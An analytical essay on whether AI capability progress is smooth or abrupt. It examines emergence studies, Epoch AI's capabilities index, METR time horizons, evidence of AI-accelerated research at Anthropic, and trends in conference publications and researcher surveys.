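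Grokking shows that a neural network can gain an ability abruptly. It is weaker evidence about language models, because they usually train on far too much text to memorise it all. Du and colleagues think a model might still memorise some patterns, such as sums, while it is far from having learned the text as a whole.

Induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, provide closer evidence. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a 2022 study by Catherine Olsson and colleagues that followed 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Loss is a graded measure, and the models' benefit from earlier text, measured in loss, rose at the same time from under 0.15 to about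 0.4 natural-logarithm units.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) connected such changes to differences between seeds. The study used Pythia, a public set of language models with saved copies from throughout training, in five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters with ten seeds each. In one task, a model had to continue a sequence it had already seen once. The probability it gave to the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The timing of the jump varied by seed. It came earlier on average in larger models and never came in some of the smaller ones.

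Probability can exaggerate a jump, because it equals *e* to the power of minus the loss. If the loss on a token falls steadily from 6 to 0, its probability is still only 5% when the loss is halfway down. The team's other results are harder to explain this way. When they took the attention weights from just after a leap and inserted them into the copy of the model saved just before it, they recovered most of the improvement. In artificial tasks where each output depended on a few particular inputs, the loss itself fell in sharp steps as the model found the right inputs for one output after another. When the team steered the model's attention towards those inputs, the steps disappeared and the model learned smoothly and almost at once.

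Baherwani and colleagues distinguish this from grokking, in which a model that already performs well on its training data suddenly improves on new cases. In their experiments, the sudden improvement is on the training data itself. They also note that their Pythia tasks are simple and that all the models have under a billion parameters, so the findings may not apply to the abilities people care about most.

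*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reported an abrupt change in a still smaller model. Hong and Hong trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds, and counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text. Loss fell smoothly over 600 passes through the training data, but partway through, the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply.

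They argue that this was a genuine reorganisation because several continuous measures changed together. But those measures all depend on sorting words into correct and incorrect, and a word is correct only if all its characters are. A three-letter word is correct 22% of the time when accuracy per character is 60%, and 73% of the time when it is 90%.

A further problem is that the pattern in Hong and Hong's main measure would appear even if the model improved gradually. They divided the output into blocks of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. This ratio started near 1 for correct words and fell, while for incorrect words it started low and rose towards 1. They interpret this as a shift from random to regular usage. But if each word is correct with probability *q*, independently of the others, the ratio is 1 − *q* for correct words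 and *q* for incorrect ones, so the first falls and the second rises as the model improves. A graded measure of how quickly the ratios change would be better evidence than the change itself.

### From loss to abilities to dates

A model's loss can fall smoothly even if its abilities appear abruptly, because loss is an average over all the tokens in a text. If a model learns ten thousand small skills at different times, each one can arrive suddenly without leaving a visible step in the average. Baherwani and colleagues interpret their results as support for this explanation, which Eric Michaud and colleagues had proposed earlier. So OpenAI's loss curve doesn't show whether any particular ability arrived gradually. It also doesn't show that the ability was unpredictable, since a developer with good graded tests might have predicted it.

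An unpredictable ability also doesn't have to produce a jump in the field's progress. Wei and colleagues plot performance against compute, and the grokking experiments plot it against training steps, rather than calendar time. Suppose success on a task rises from 10% to 90% over a tenfold increase in compute, which would look steep on a graph of performance against compute. If the compute of leading models grows 4.2-fold a year and developers release models regularly, the rise will take about 19 months. If a company increases its compute tenfold in one step, the whole rise will arrive with one release, even if someone predicted it exactly.

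Random variation between training runs can also spread out an ability's arrival over time. If each run at some size has a 10% chance of producing the ability, most companies that train a model of that size will miss it, but there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent runs will succeed. The ability then reaches the frontier early, by luck, and becomes common only as models grow. It will still look like a leap to the company that gets it and to anyone comparing that company's last two models.

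## Measured capability over time

Most benchmark scores are the percentage of tasks that a model solves. A percentage can't fall below 0 or rise above 100, so when models improve at a constant pace, their scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. To tell a leap in capability from the fast middle stretch, researchers need a scale that still works when old tests become too easy. The two best-known attempts at such a scale are the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon.

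### One scale from many benchmarks

Epoch AI's index assigns every model a capability *C*, and every benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. It then assumes that

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how fast scores change on either side of that point. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, and the best model gains 15 points of capability every year.

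| Year | Capability | Score on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 135 | 5% |
| 3 | 150 | 50% |
| 4 | 165 | 95% |
| 5 | 180 | 99.8% |

Someone who followed only this benchmark would see almost no progress in the second year, then two huge leaps, then stagnation. With these numbers, the benchmark is useful only while the best model is within about 15 points of its difficulty. A field that gains 14 points a year crosses that range in about two years, which helps explain why developers must keep replacing their tests.

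Nobody can observe *C* or *D* directly, so Epoch AI estimates them together from the scores. This works because many models have taken several of the same tests. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.2, and a model scores 95% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. By the formula, the model is about 15 points above the first and 5 below the second, so the second is 20 points harder. Another model that took only the hard test and scored 73% would be 5 points above that test's difficulty, and therefore 10 points above the first model. Epoch AI does this for well over a hundred models at once, finding the values that best match all the scores. The position of zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

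Small differences on the index mean little. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0 in the data behind Epoch AI's first analysis of acceleration, but GPT-5.2 led by 153.3 to 153.1 in the version Epoch AI used in September 2026. The 90% intervals for recent models are typically three to six points wide, which is equivalent to several months of progress at the current pace.

### Measuring tasks in hours

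METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no existing benchmark was both easy enough to measure GPT-2 and hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so METR combined three. One has 66 single steps from software work, each taking 1 to 30 seconds. Another, RE-Bench, has problems that most experts can make progress on in eight hours.

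A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. It is not how long the model itself can work. METR finds it by fitting the same kind of S-shaped curve as Epoch AI, with the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty. Suppose a model has a one-hour horizon and its odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length. It will succeed on 50% of one-hour tasks, 33% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. It reaches 80% only when tasks are as short as 15 minutes, so the one-hour figure would mislead someone who needs reliable work.

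On METR's first version of the measure, the horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019, five minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, and a little over two hours for GPT-5 in 2025. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. After METR added longer tasks in early 2026, estimates of the recent doubling time fell to about three and a half months.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it could put Claude Mythos Preview only at "at least 16 hours". Strong models fail too few of the tasks for a precise estimate. With the curve in the example above, a model that solves 80% of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of 32 hours, and one that solves 90% has a horizon of 72 hours, so a few lucky or unlucky results can double the estimate. The interval was already wide for Claude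 Opus 4.5 in November 2025, at 1.8 to 20 hours around an estimate of 4.8 hours.

*Over eight months of progress in two* estimated a time horizon for Mythos Preview above the measurement ceiling. It converted the model's gain on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon and applied them to Claude Opus 4.6's roughly 12 hours, which gives 87 hours, or more than two working weeks. METR's measurement neither confirms nor contradicts this estimate, which assumes that the relationship between the two scales still holds at lengths where METR has hardly any tasks.

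### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a comparison of eight kinds of growth curve on four measures. The simplest was a straight line. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. A third allowed a single bend, and the remaining five grew steadily steeper, up to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each one to the early models, measured its errors over the following six months, added one more data point, and repeated. It also checked whether the ranking of the curves changed when it left out individual models or short stretches of the data. A company that releases models more often can seem to progress faster, so one version of the test used interpolation to fill in the days between releases.

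Three of the measures showed an acceleration: the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index built from mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath. The two separate lines predicted best on all three. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The future pace is therefore very uncertain, since two straight lines imply steady progress from now on, while a hyperbola implies further acceleration.

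The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. In this test, models write code for machine-learning problems, with five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

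Reasoning may not be the only cause of the acceleration on the other measures. Within the same few months, developers made heavier use of reinforcement learning and let models spend more compute on each answer. These changes mostly appeared in the same models, so a trend line can't separate their effects.

### How large was the jump?

Epoch AI repeated the two-line fit on data from 1 September 2026. The best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year on the index, while the best other models had gained 6. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the two lines were 4.7 points apart. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the older rate of 6 points a year, which is a small jump by AI Impacts' standard.

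The steeper slope soon contributed more than the initial jump. By June 2026 the reasoning line was 18 points above where the older line would have been, a level the older line would have taken nearly three more years to reach. The initial jump accounts for only about a quarter of that gap.

The first scores were not enough to show that the older trend had broken. Epoch AI calculates that, on that trend, the next record-setting model in September 2024 would have scored between 127 and 138, and o1-mini scored 136.6. The full version of o1, which scored 142.7 in December, was the first to clearly exceed that range.

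Epoch AI's earlier estimate dates the acceleration to 8 April 2024, five months before any reasoning model came out. Epoch AI fitted two connected line segments to the 17 models that had set records between December 2021 and December 2025, trying 5,000 dates for the break. The slope rose from 8.3 points a year before the break to 15.5 after it. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ending just over three weeks before o1-preview came out. If the acceleration began that early, reasoning models can't have started it.

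But that method required the two segments to meet, which rules out a jump. If progress did jump in September 2024, the best continuous line would have to start climbing earlier to reach the higher level in time. Extended backwards, the lines from September 2026 cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning models. The earlier method could therefore have found a bend around April even if nothing had changed until September. The interval doesn't account for this possibility because it comes from the same method. Epoch AI's analysis of METR's time horizons put the change in October 2024, with a smaller acceleration of 40%. The date is uncertain by some months, but both methods show a change of rate in 2024.

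### Do the points mean anything?

Anyone who says that progress on an index accelerated has to assume that a ten-point gain means the same at the top of the scale as at the bottom. A sceptic can deny this. Suppose the best models score 100, 110 and 120 in successive years. Replacing each score *C* with 2^(*C*/10) gives 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096, which keeps the models in the same order but makes steady progress look like acceleration. Taking the logarithm of the original scores would instead make the same progress look like a slowdown.

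On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, every ten points on the index multiply a model's odds of solving a task by about 7.4, wherever the model starts. This is a reasonable definition of equal steps, but it doesn't make them equally useful or equally hard to achieve. METR's hours are easier to understand, but they also require a choice of scale. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals accelerates when measured in hours and rises in a straight line when measured in logarithms, as Epoch AI did. A two-hour task also need not be twice as hard as a one-hour task.

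A stronger reply is that relabelling can't easily remove a sudden break. A smooth change of scale can straighten a smooth curve, but to straighten one that bends sharply in 2024, the new scale would need a kink at exactly the scores that models had reached by then. METR's measure would need its own kink at the corresponding task length. Some comparisons, such as o1's lead over GPT-4.5, would also hold on any scale that keeps models in the same order. GPT-4.5, the best model on Epoch AI's non-reasoning line, came out two months after o1 and scored five points lower, and their 90% intervals do not overlap.

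Shared flaws in the benchmarks are harder to dismiss. All three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted and where answers are easy to check. The three results are therefore much weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be, and Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks that are harder to check. Better programming is a real ability even if developers aimed for it, but it supports a claim about programming and mathematics. The evidence for a general acceleration is much thinner.

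Revenue avoids the problem of benchmarks and has a clear unit. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and that Anthropic's share of the total was rising, which could make total growth accelerate even if neither company's growth did.

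The capability trend for the whole field can mislead, because it can accelerate even when no part of the field has sped up. For example, suppose one company earns $10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns $1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although each company's growth rate stays the same.

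### One model, several verdicts

Whether Claude Mythos Preview was a leap depends on the measure and the baseline. Critics considered it near the trend for its size, and even its five-month lead on Anthropic's own index shrinks when it is compared with the whole field. Epoch AI's September table doesn't include Mythos Preview, but the model scored about 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, while Epoch AI's trend line for the best reasoning models stood at about 159.5 in the week of the announcement. If the two versions roughly agree, Mythos Preview was little more than a month ahead of the field's trend. Anthropic had been behind that trend, with Claude Opus 4.6 about two points below it in February, so part of the leap was catching up. Just over two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 on Epoch AI's index, 1.6 points above the trend line.

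On cyber tasks, however, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) placed the model above the earlier trend, which agrees with Epoch AI's separate estimate of a seven-month lead. This is consistent with the general index, which averages over many skills, so a large gain in one can leave the total close to trend. The cyber result is more relevant to someone defending a hospital's network, while the index is more relevant to someone forecasting the progress of AI as a whole.

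### Anthropic since October 2025

The most detailed evidence of a further acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From mid-August to late October, METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff to assess how fast the company's models were improving and how much of any speed-up came from its use of AI in its own research.

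METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published estimate, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is less certain overall than this interval implies, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

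METR's data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. thezvi grants that, with public models only, one could argue for a single step at Mythos Preview and no other change of pace, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. Anthropic's technical report on a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7 without the newest of these models.

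As a rough check, Epoch AI's public scores put Anthropic's best model at 126.5 in February 2024, 146.9 in September 2025 and 162.5 in June 2026. The score rose by 12.9 points a year in the first period and 22.4 in the second, or 1.7 times as fast. But the data of 1 September contain no better Anthropic model, and if the second period runs to the end of August, the rate falls to about 17 points a year, only 1.3 times the earlier one. With so few models, the size of the acceleration can depend heavily on the end date, so including unreleased models from the later months can make a large difference.

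Two things could reconcile a doubling at Anthropic with Epoch AI's finding that the best public reasoning models have advanced in a straight line since September 2024. First, Anthropic was about five points below Epoch AI's line in September 2025 and half a point above it the following June, and a company must improve faster than the frontier to catch up with it. Second, Epoch AI's line covers only public models, so Anthropic's internal models would raise the frontier once they were released, and the line could then bend upwards. A company can't keep catching up once it is in the lead, so data from 2027 should help to tell these explanations apart.

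METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes a majority of the current speed-up to AI, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate as about 80%, with large uncertainty. METR says other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant to human researchers and had done little fully autonomous work so far.

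Estimates of how much AI helps individual researchers are higher and less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic staff with access to the most capable internal model said on average that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people answered quickly and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so eight times the code does not mean eight times the results. For instance, if research output grew with the square root of the amount of code and nothing else changed, it would rise 2.8-fold. In all the models Kwa tried, each researcher's output more than doubled, but this result depends on the newer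 code being as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

METR's estimate could exaggerate the gain, because Anthropic's index, like Epoch AI's, favours tasks that are easy to check. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison. Outsiders can't properly assess these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but says publishing the details would risk showing competitors how to go faster.

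METR saw a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and judged that the redacted public version understated how much acceleration was already under way. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had passed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

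If METR is right, Anthropic's models speed up research that people still direct, so they already resemble the mediocre self-improvers that Christiano expected to come before great ones. METR found no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, and sees a significant risk that the pace will keep rising beyond about double. It is not confident about this, because its view of the obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information.

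## What publications, interviews and surveys show about the field

Two studies of conference papers examine how much of AI research concerns language models and whether researchers turned to them gradually or all at once, which capability scores can't show. The studies seem to disagree, since one describes an abrupt surge after 2022 and the other describes a steady climb from 2020.

### A surge or a steady climb

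Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, collected 80,814 papers that five leading conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025. ACL covers language, CVPR covers computer vision, and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS cover machine learning in general. Software assigned keywords to each paper based on its title and any keywords its authors had supplied. Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". The number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban call this a phase transition, by analogy with abrupt changes in physics.

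Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs*, searched the full text of 7,650 papers from ten natural language processing conferences, beginning with ACL 2020 and ending with EMNLP 2023, for "language model" and two common abbreviations. The share of papers with at least one mention rose from 35% to 84%, by about five percentage points per conference.

Both results can be correct because a keyword is a much stricter test than a mention. Suppose a researcher in 2021 adapts BERT, a language network that Google released in 2018, to detect sarcasm. The paper's keywords are "sarcasm" and "BERT", and its text calls BERT a pre-trained language model. Only the full-text search counts this paper. In 2024 the researcher repeats the work with a newer system and titles the paper "Detecting sarcasm with large language models". Both searches count this one, so the keyword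 count rises from zero to one even though the researcher's subject is the same.

New labels make the growth of language model research look larger than it was. At ACL, the number of papers with the keyword "large language models" rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025, partly because researchers renamed work of a kind that already existed. The older keyword "pre-trained language models" peaked in 2021. The broader count of 3,720 papers avoids this problem by including both labels, but it still misses earlier papers whose keywords named only a model.

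Raw counts also rise when conferences grow, and these conferences more than doubled in size in three years:

| Year | All papers | With a "language model" keyword | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,733 | under 340 | under 3.9% |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 944 | 7.8% |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 3,720 | 18.8% |

The count rose about elevenfold from 2022 to 2025, while the share rose a little under fivefold, which is still steep. Comparing shares instead of counts matters more for reinforcement learning, which Khanbayov and Kurban use as their example of smooth growth. The number of reinforcement learning papers rose from about 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, but their share rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%, so most of the increase came from the growth of the conferences.

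The full-text percentages have the opposite weakness. A share that starts at 35% can't triple, and a paper that mentions language models once counts as much as one that is entirely about them. Zhu and Rzeszotarski therefore also counted mentions, which averaged 4.29 per paper at ACL 2020. If authors who used the term kept using it equally often, this average would grow in proportion to the share of papers that mention it. The average stayed within 10% of that expected value for the first five conferences, but from 2022 it grew much faster. At EMNLP 2023 it was about 27 mentions per paper, 168% above the expected value of about 10. The same set of papers thus shows a steady spread of the topic and a sharp rise in how much authors wrote about it.

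A third count lies between the two. For *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to identify papers about large language models from the titles and abstracts of papers at 77 computer science conferences. This method avoids a fixed list of keywords but relies on the model to classify papers correctly. It found 503 papers in 2019, 1,105 in 2020, 1,595 in 2021, 2,027 in 2022, 3,854 in 2023 and 7,109 in 2024. Growth had slowed to 27% in 2022, but the number of papers nearly doubled in each of the next two years.

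In the terms used for capability, this looks like a change of rate around 2023. The subject appears to have come from almost nothing mostly because the keyword test is strict and the label is new.

### One name for changing systems

The term "language model" stayed the same while the systems it referred to changed. Zhu and Rzeszotarski compare this to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one until none of the originals is left. They counted how often papers named each of 103 models. At EMNLP 2020, BERT and its derivatives made up 55% of mentions, older recurrent networks 20%, and the GPT family 5%. Three years later, the GPT family led with 30%, while BERT and its derivatives had fallen to 25% and recurrent networks to 2%.

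Researchers also began replacing models faster. Zhu and Rzeszotarski measured how much the mix of models overlapped between pairs of conferences, with 100% meaning an identical mix. Consecutive conferences usually overlapped by 71% to 86%. EMNLP 2023 overlapped by only 52% with ACL 2023, held about six months earlier, and by 42% with EMNLP 2022.

BERT fills in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap, so it isn't a language model under the strict definition, which requires predicting the next piece of text from what came before. Zhu and Rzeszotarski used the broadest definition because they were studying how researchers use the term. Their results show why a long series of papers about "language models" is poor evidence that the underlying systems changed gradually. Keeping an old name makes research look more continuous than it was, and adopting a new one has the opposite effect.

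Researchers used the term "language model" for different systems even within the same year. In the quarter of EMNLP 2023 papers that mentioned language models most often, the BERT family's share of model mentions was 19%, down from 56% in 2020. In the quarter that mentioned them least, the share was still above 40%. To interpret a 2023 claim that "language models" have a certain weakness, a reader therefore has to know which systems were tested.

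### The spread across subfields

Language models dominate research on language but not the rest of AI. In Xia and colleagues' data for 2024, they were the subject of more than 60% of papers at the main language conferences, around 20% at machine learning conferences, more than 10% at human-computer interaction conferences and about 10% at computer vision conferences. The share was lowest in theoretical computer science.

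In *LLLMs*, Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar ranking of fields among preprints, which researchers post online before or instead of formal publication. By early 2025, language models featured in around 80% of abstracts filed under language and 50 to 60% of those under general AI, but in fewer than 20% of those under machine learning or computer vision. Counting papers by keyword is a stricter test and again gives much lower numbers. Khanbayov and Kurban found about 70 papers with the keyword "vision-language models" at CVPR in 2025, or 2.4% of the conference's papers.

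Measured by share of papers, language models are one part of a wider field, as the sceptic says. Other topics have also grown quickly. Diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step, had almost no papers before 2021 and 2,101 in 2025, more than a tenth of the total at the five conferences. But paper shares don't measure how many kinds of task a single system can do, so they don't show whether language models are "narrow" in that sense.

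The boundaries between subfields are also moving, because language researchers increasingly publish at general machine learning venues. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) followed 4,181 established researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the subfield concerned with human language. Until 2020 they published 76 to 80% of their work at language venues, but by 2025 this had fallen to 63%. The share at general machine learning venues rose from about 4% in 2015 to 31% in 2025. Among newcomers who started out with at least three first-author papers on language, the proportion who published mostly at general machine learning venues rose from 5% in 2019 to 21% in 2024.

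Jurgens attributes the move toward general machine learning venues more to changing publishing habits than to changing topics. Recognition may be one attraction, since he estimates that a language paper at a general machine learning venue receives 75 to 118% more citations than it would have at a language venue. The yearly figures may overstate the move, because machine learning conferences have grown faster than language conferences. When Jurgens compares each author's work before and after the start of 2021, the share at general machine learning venues rises by an average of 8.6 percentage points. His automatic classifier was also least precise at those venues, where about a fifth of the papers it labelled as language research were something else.

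The growth in language-model papers at NeurIPS comes both from machine learning researchers who have taken up the subject and from language researchers who used to publish at other conferences. The growth is therefore only partly evidence that language models have spread from one subfield into the others.

### Has research become narrower?

The five largest topics at ACL account for a growing share of its papers, according to Khanbayov and Kurban, while older specialities, such as working out which sense of a word is meant in a sentence, have levelled off or shrunk. Papers on neural machine translation peaked at 64 in 2019. At NeurIPS, a larger and broader conference, established subjects still have many papers but make up a smaller share of the total.

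In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether research had narrowed, using 2.5 million papers from five disciplines. For each year from 2015 to 2025, they measured the distance between pairs of papers by comparing how often each word occurred in them. The distance is 0 if the two papers use the same words equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. The average distance hardly changed in mathematics and physics. In computer science it fell in an almost straight line from 2015, slowing slightly after 2021. Research in computer science had therefore been converging for years before ChatGPT, which Bekkerman and colleagues attribute to the rise of deep learning and then generative AI.

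The measure can make computer science look narrower even if AI research itself is as varied as ever. As AI's share of the field grows, two papers picked at random are more likely both to be about AI. The chance is 9% if AI makes up 30% of the papers, and 36% if it makes up 60%. Standard phrases can also distort the measure. Health and life sciences also seemed to narrow sharply after 2022, but much of the effect disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed stock wording about licences, open-source disclosures and authors' roles.

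Concentration on a single model may have peaked. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language research, cited BERT. No other paper had ever been cited by as many as 30% in one year. Zhu and Rzeszotarski found that in around 80% of papers, one family of models was mentioned more than all others combined. By EMNLP 2023, that share had fallen to 70%. Researchers were converging on one general approach but working with more models within it.

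### Why papers come in waves

Interviews with researchers suggest why a surge in papers doesn't necessarily mean a surge in capability. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 people in language research for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. The interviews ran from November 2022 to May 2023, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The interviewees described a cycle that repeats every few years. After an important paper, many researchers apply its method to one task after another, which Gururaja and colleagues call the exploit phase. This work is likely to succeed and fairly easy to publish, and one interviewee called it "picking the low-hanging fruit". Once the obvious applications run out, the explore phase begins. Researchers study the method's flaws, try to make it more efficient and look for alternatives, until an alternative starts a new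 cycle. An interviewee who had worked in computer vision remembered the same rush after AlexNet.

During an exploit phase, a method that is easy to reuse will produce a surge of papers, whether it improved results enormously or only a little. Shared software makes reuse easier. Interviewees recalled spending most of their time rebuilding other people's systems from scratch, whereas students can now get leading results within an hour of starting on a problem. The surge can come well after the advance behind it. Khanbayov and Kurban examined five cases, including transformers and diffusion models, and found that about two years passed on average between a topic's first appearance at scale and its surge across conferences. Paper counts can also miss advances, because some of the companies that build leading models publish little about them.

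The interviewees disagreed about whether scaling up language models was part of this cycle. Some saw it as exploiting a reliable recipe, in which more resources produce more useful behaviour. A minority thought it was new, because earlier attempts to scale up had produced diminishing returns, while recent ones had produced emergent abilities. The interviews show that experienced researchers were divided, but they do not settle the dispute about emergence.

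They agreed more about the pace of progress on benchmarks. One recalled that researchers spent about 20 years improving scores at labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, while models now master most new benchmarks within a few years or even months. But nearly all considered benchmarks increasingly inadequate, and most said that a model can solve a dataset without solving the problem behind it.

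The interviews record the memories of a small group of researchers, mostly at North American institutions, who had each published at least three papers in the area. People describing how their field changed during their careers are likely to remember the turning points better than the ordinary years. The interviews are good evidence of how the changes felt and what incentives researchers had to follow them, but much weaker evidence of how large each change was.

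### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society for the whole field, included a survey in its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). The survey's most widely reported result was that 76% of respondents considered it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield artificial general intelligence.

The survey had 475 respondents. About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, around a fifth were students, and 53% were in North America. Respondents chose which of the report's topics to answer questions about. About 55% took the questions on reasoning and 31% those on AI with a physical body, such as robots. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* presented the 76% as a share of all 475, but if the questions on general intelligence were also optional,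 the figure describes a smaller, self-selected group. If that group were 31% of the sample, for instance, it would be about 147 people, and the margin of error from chance alone would be roughly seven points. Self-selection could have a larger effect, which nobody can calculate from the percentages.

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* narrowed the survey question in its headline, since "current AI approaches" covers more than language models. The question was also only about scaling, so someone who expected language models to reach general intelligence after one further invention, such as a better form of memory, could have answered "very unlikely". Other answers suggest that many respondents had additional methods in mind. Of those who took the questions on reasoning, 62% estimated that symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic,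 would have to make up at least half of a system that reasons as well as people do.

The survey gives little support to either side in the dispute over whether progress is gradual, because a respondent who doubts that scaling will be enough may expect either slow progress or a leap from a new idea.

The survey is also old by the standards of this field. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), the panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. The meaning of "current AI approaches", like that of "language model", changes over time. Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning and on software that lets models use tools, so an answer from that period may not apply to the methods of 2026. The shifting meaning will also make it hard to say whether the 76% were right, because if general intelligence arrives, people will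 argue over how much of the result came from scaling.

### Forecasts, outcomes and surprise

Khanbayov and Kurban came close to making a forecast in advance when they tested whether publication data can predict which topics will surge. Their rule flagged a topic if it was recent, growing fast, present at three or more of the five conferences, and still fairly small. They set the thresholds using data up to 2021, applied the rule to 223 topics as they stood in 2022, and checked which ones had at least tripled their number of papers in any year from 2023 to 2025.

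Thirty topics had at least tripled their number of papers by 2025. The rule for predicting these surges had flagged 71 topics, including 19 of the 30, so it caught 63% of the surges but was wrong about 73% of the topics it flagged. Picking 71 topics at random would have caught between nine and ten. The rule missed the study of how neural networks work internally because that topic was too old to qualify, and it wrongly flagged federated learning, in which many devices train a model without pooling their data. A topic that merely kept its share of papers would have had 2.3 times as many in 2025, so a topic could triple its papers by increasing its share by only about a third. Surges of attention remain hard to predict, and Khanbayov and Kurban present the rule only as a way to narrow down what to watch.

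Expectations about capability have also been wrong. PaLM, for example, beat chance on the Word in Context test without the change that GPT-3's developers had suggested. According to the AAAI report, five years earlier most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading system's behaviour with plain English instructions, such as telling it to answer as a peaceful and wise person would. This is a recollection rather than a recorded forecast, and people can misremember what they used to expect.

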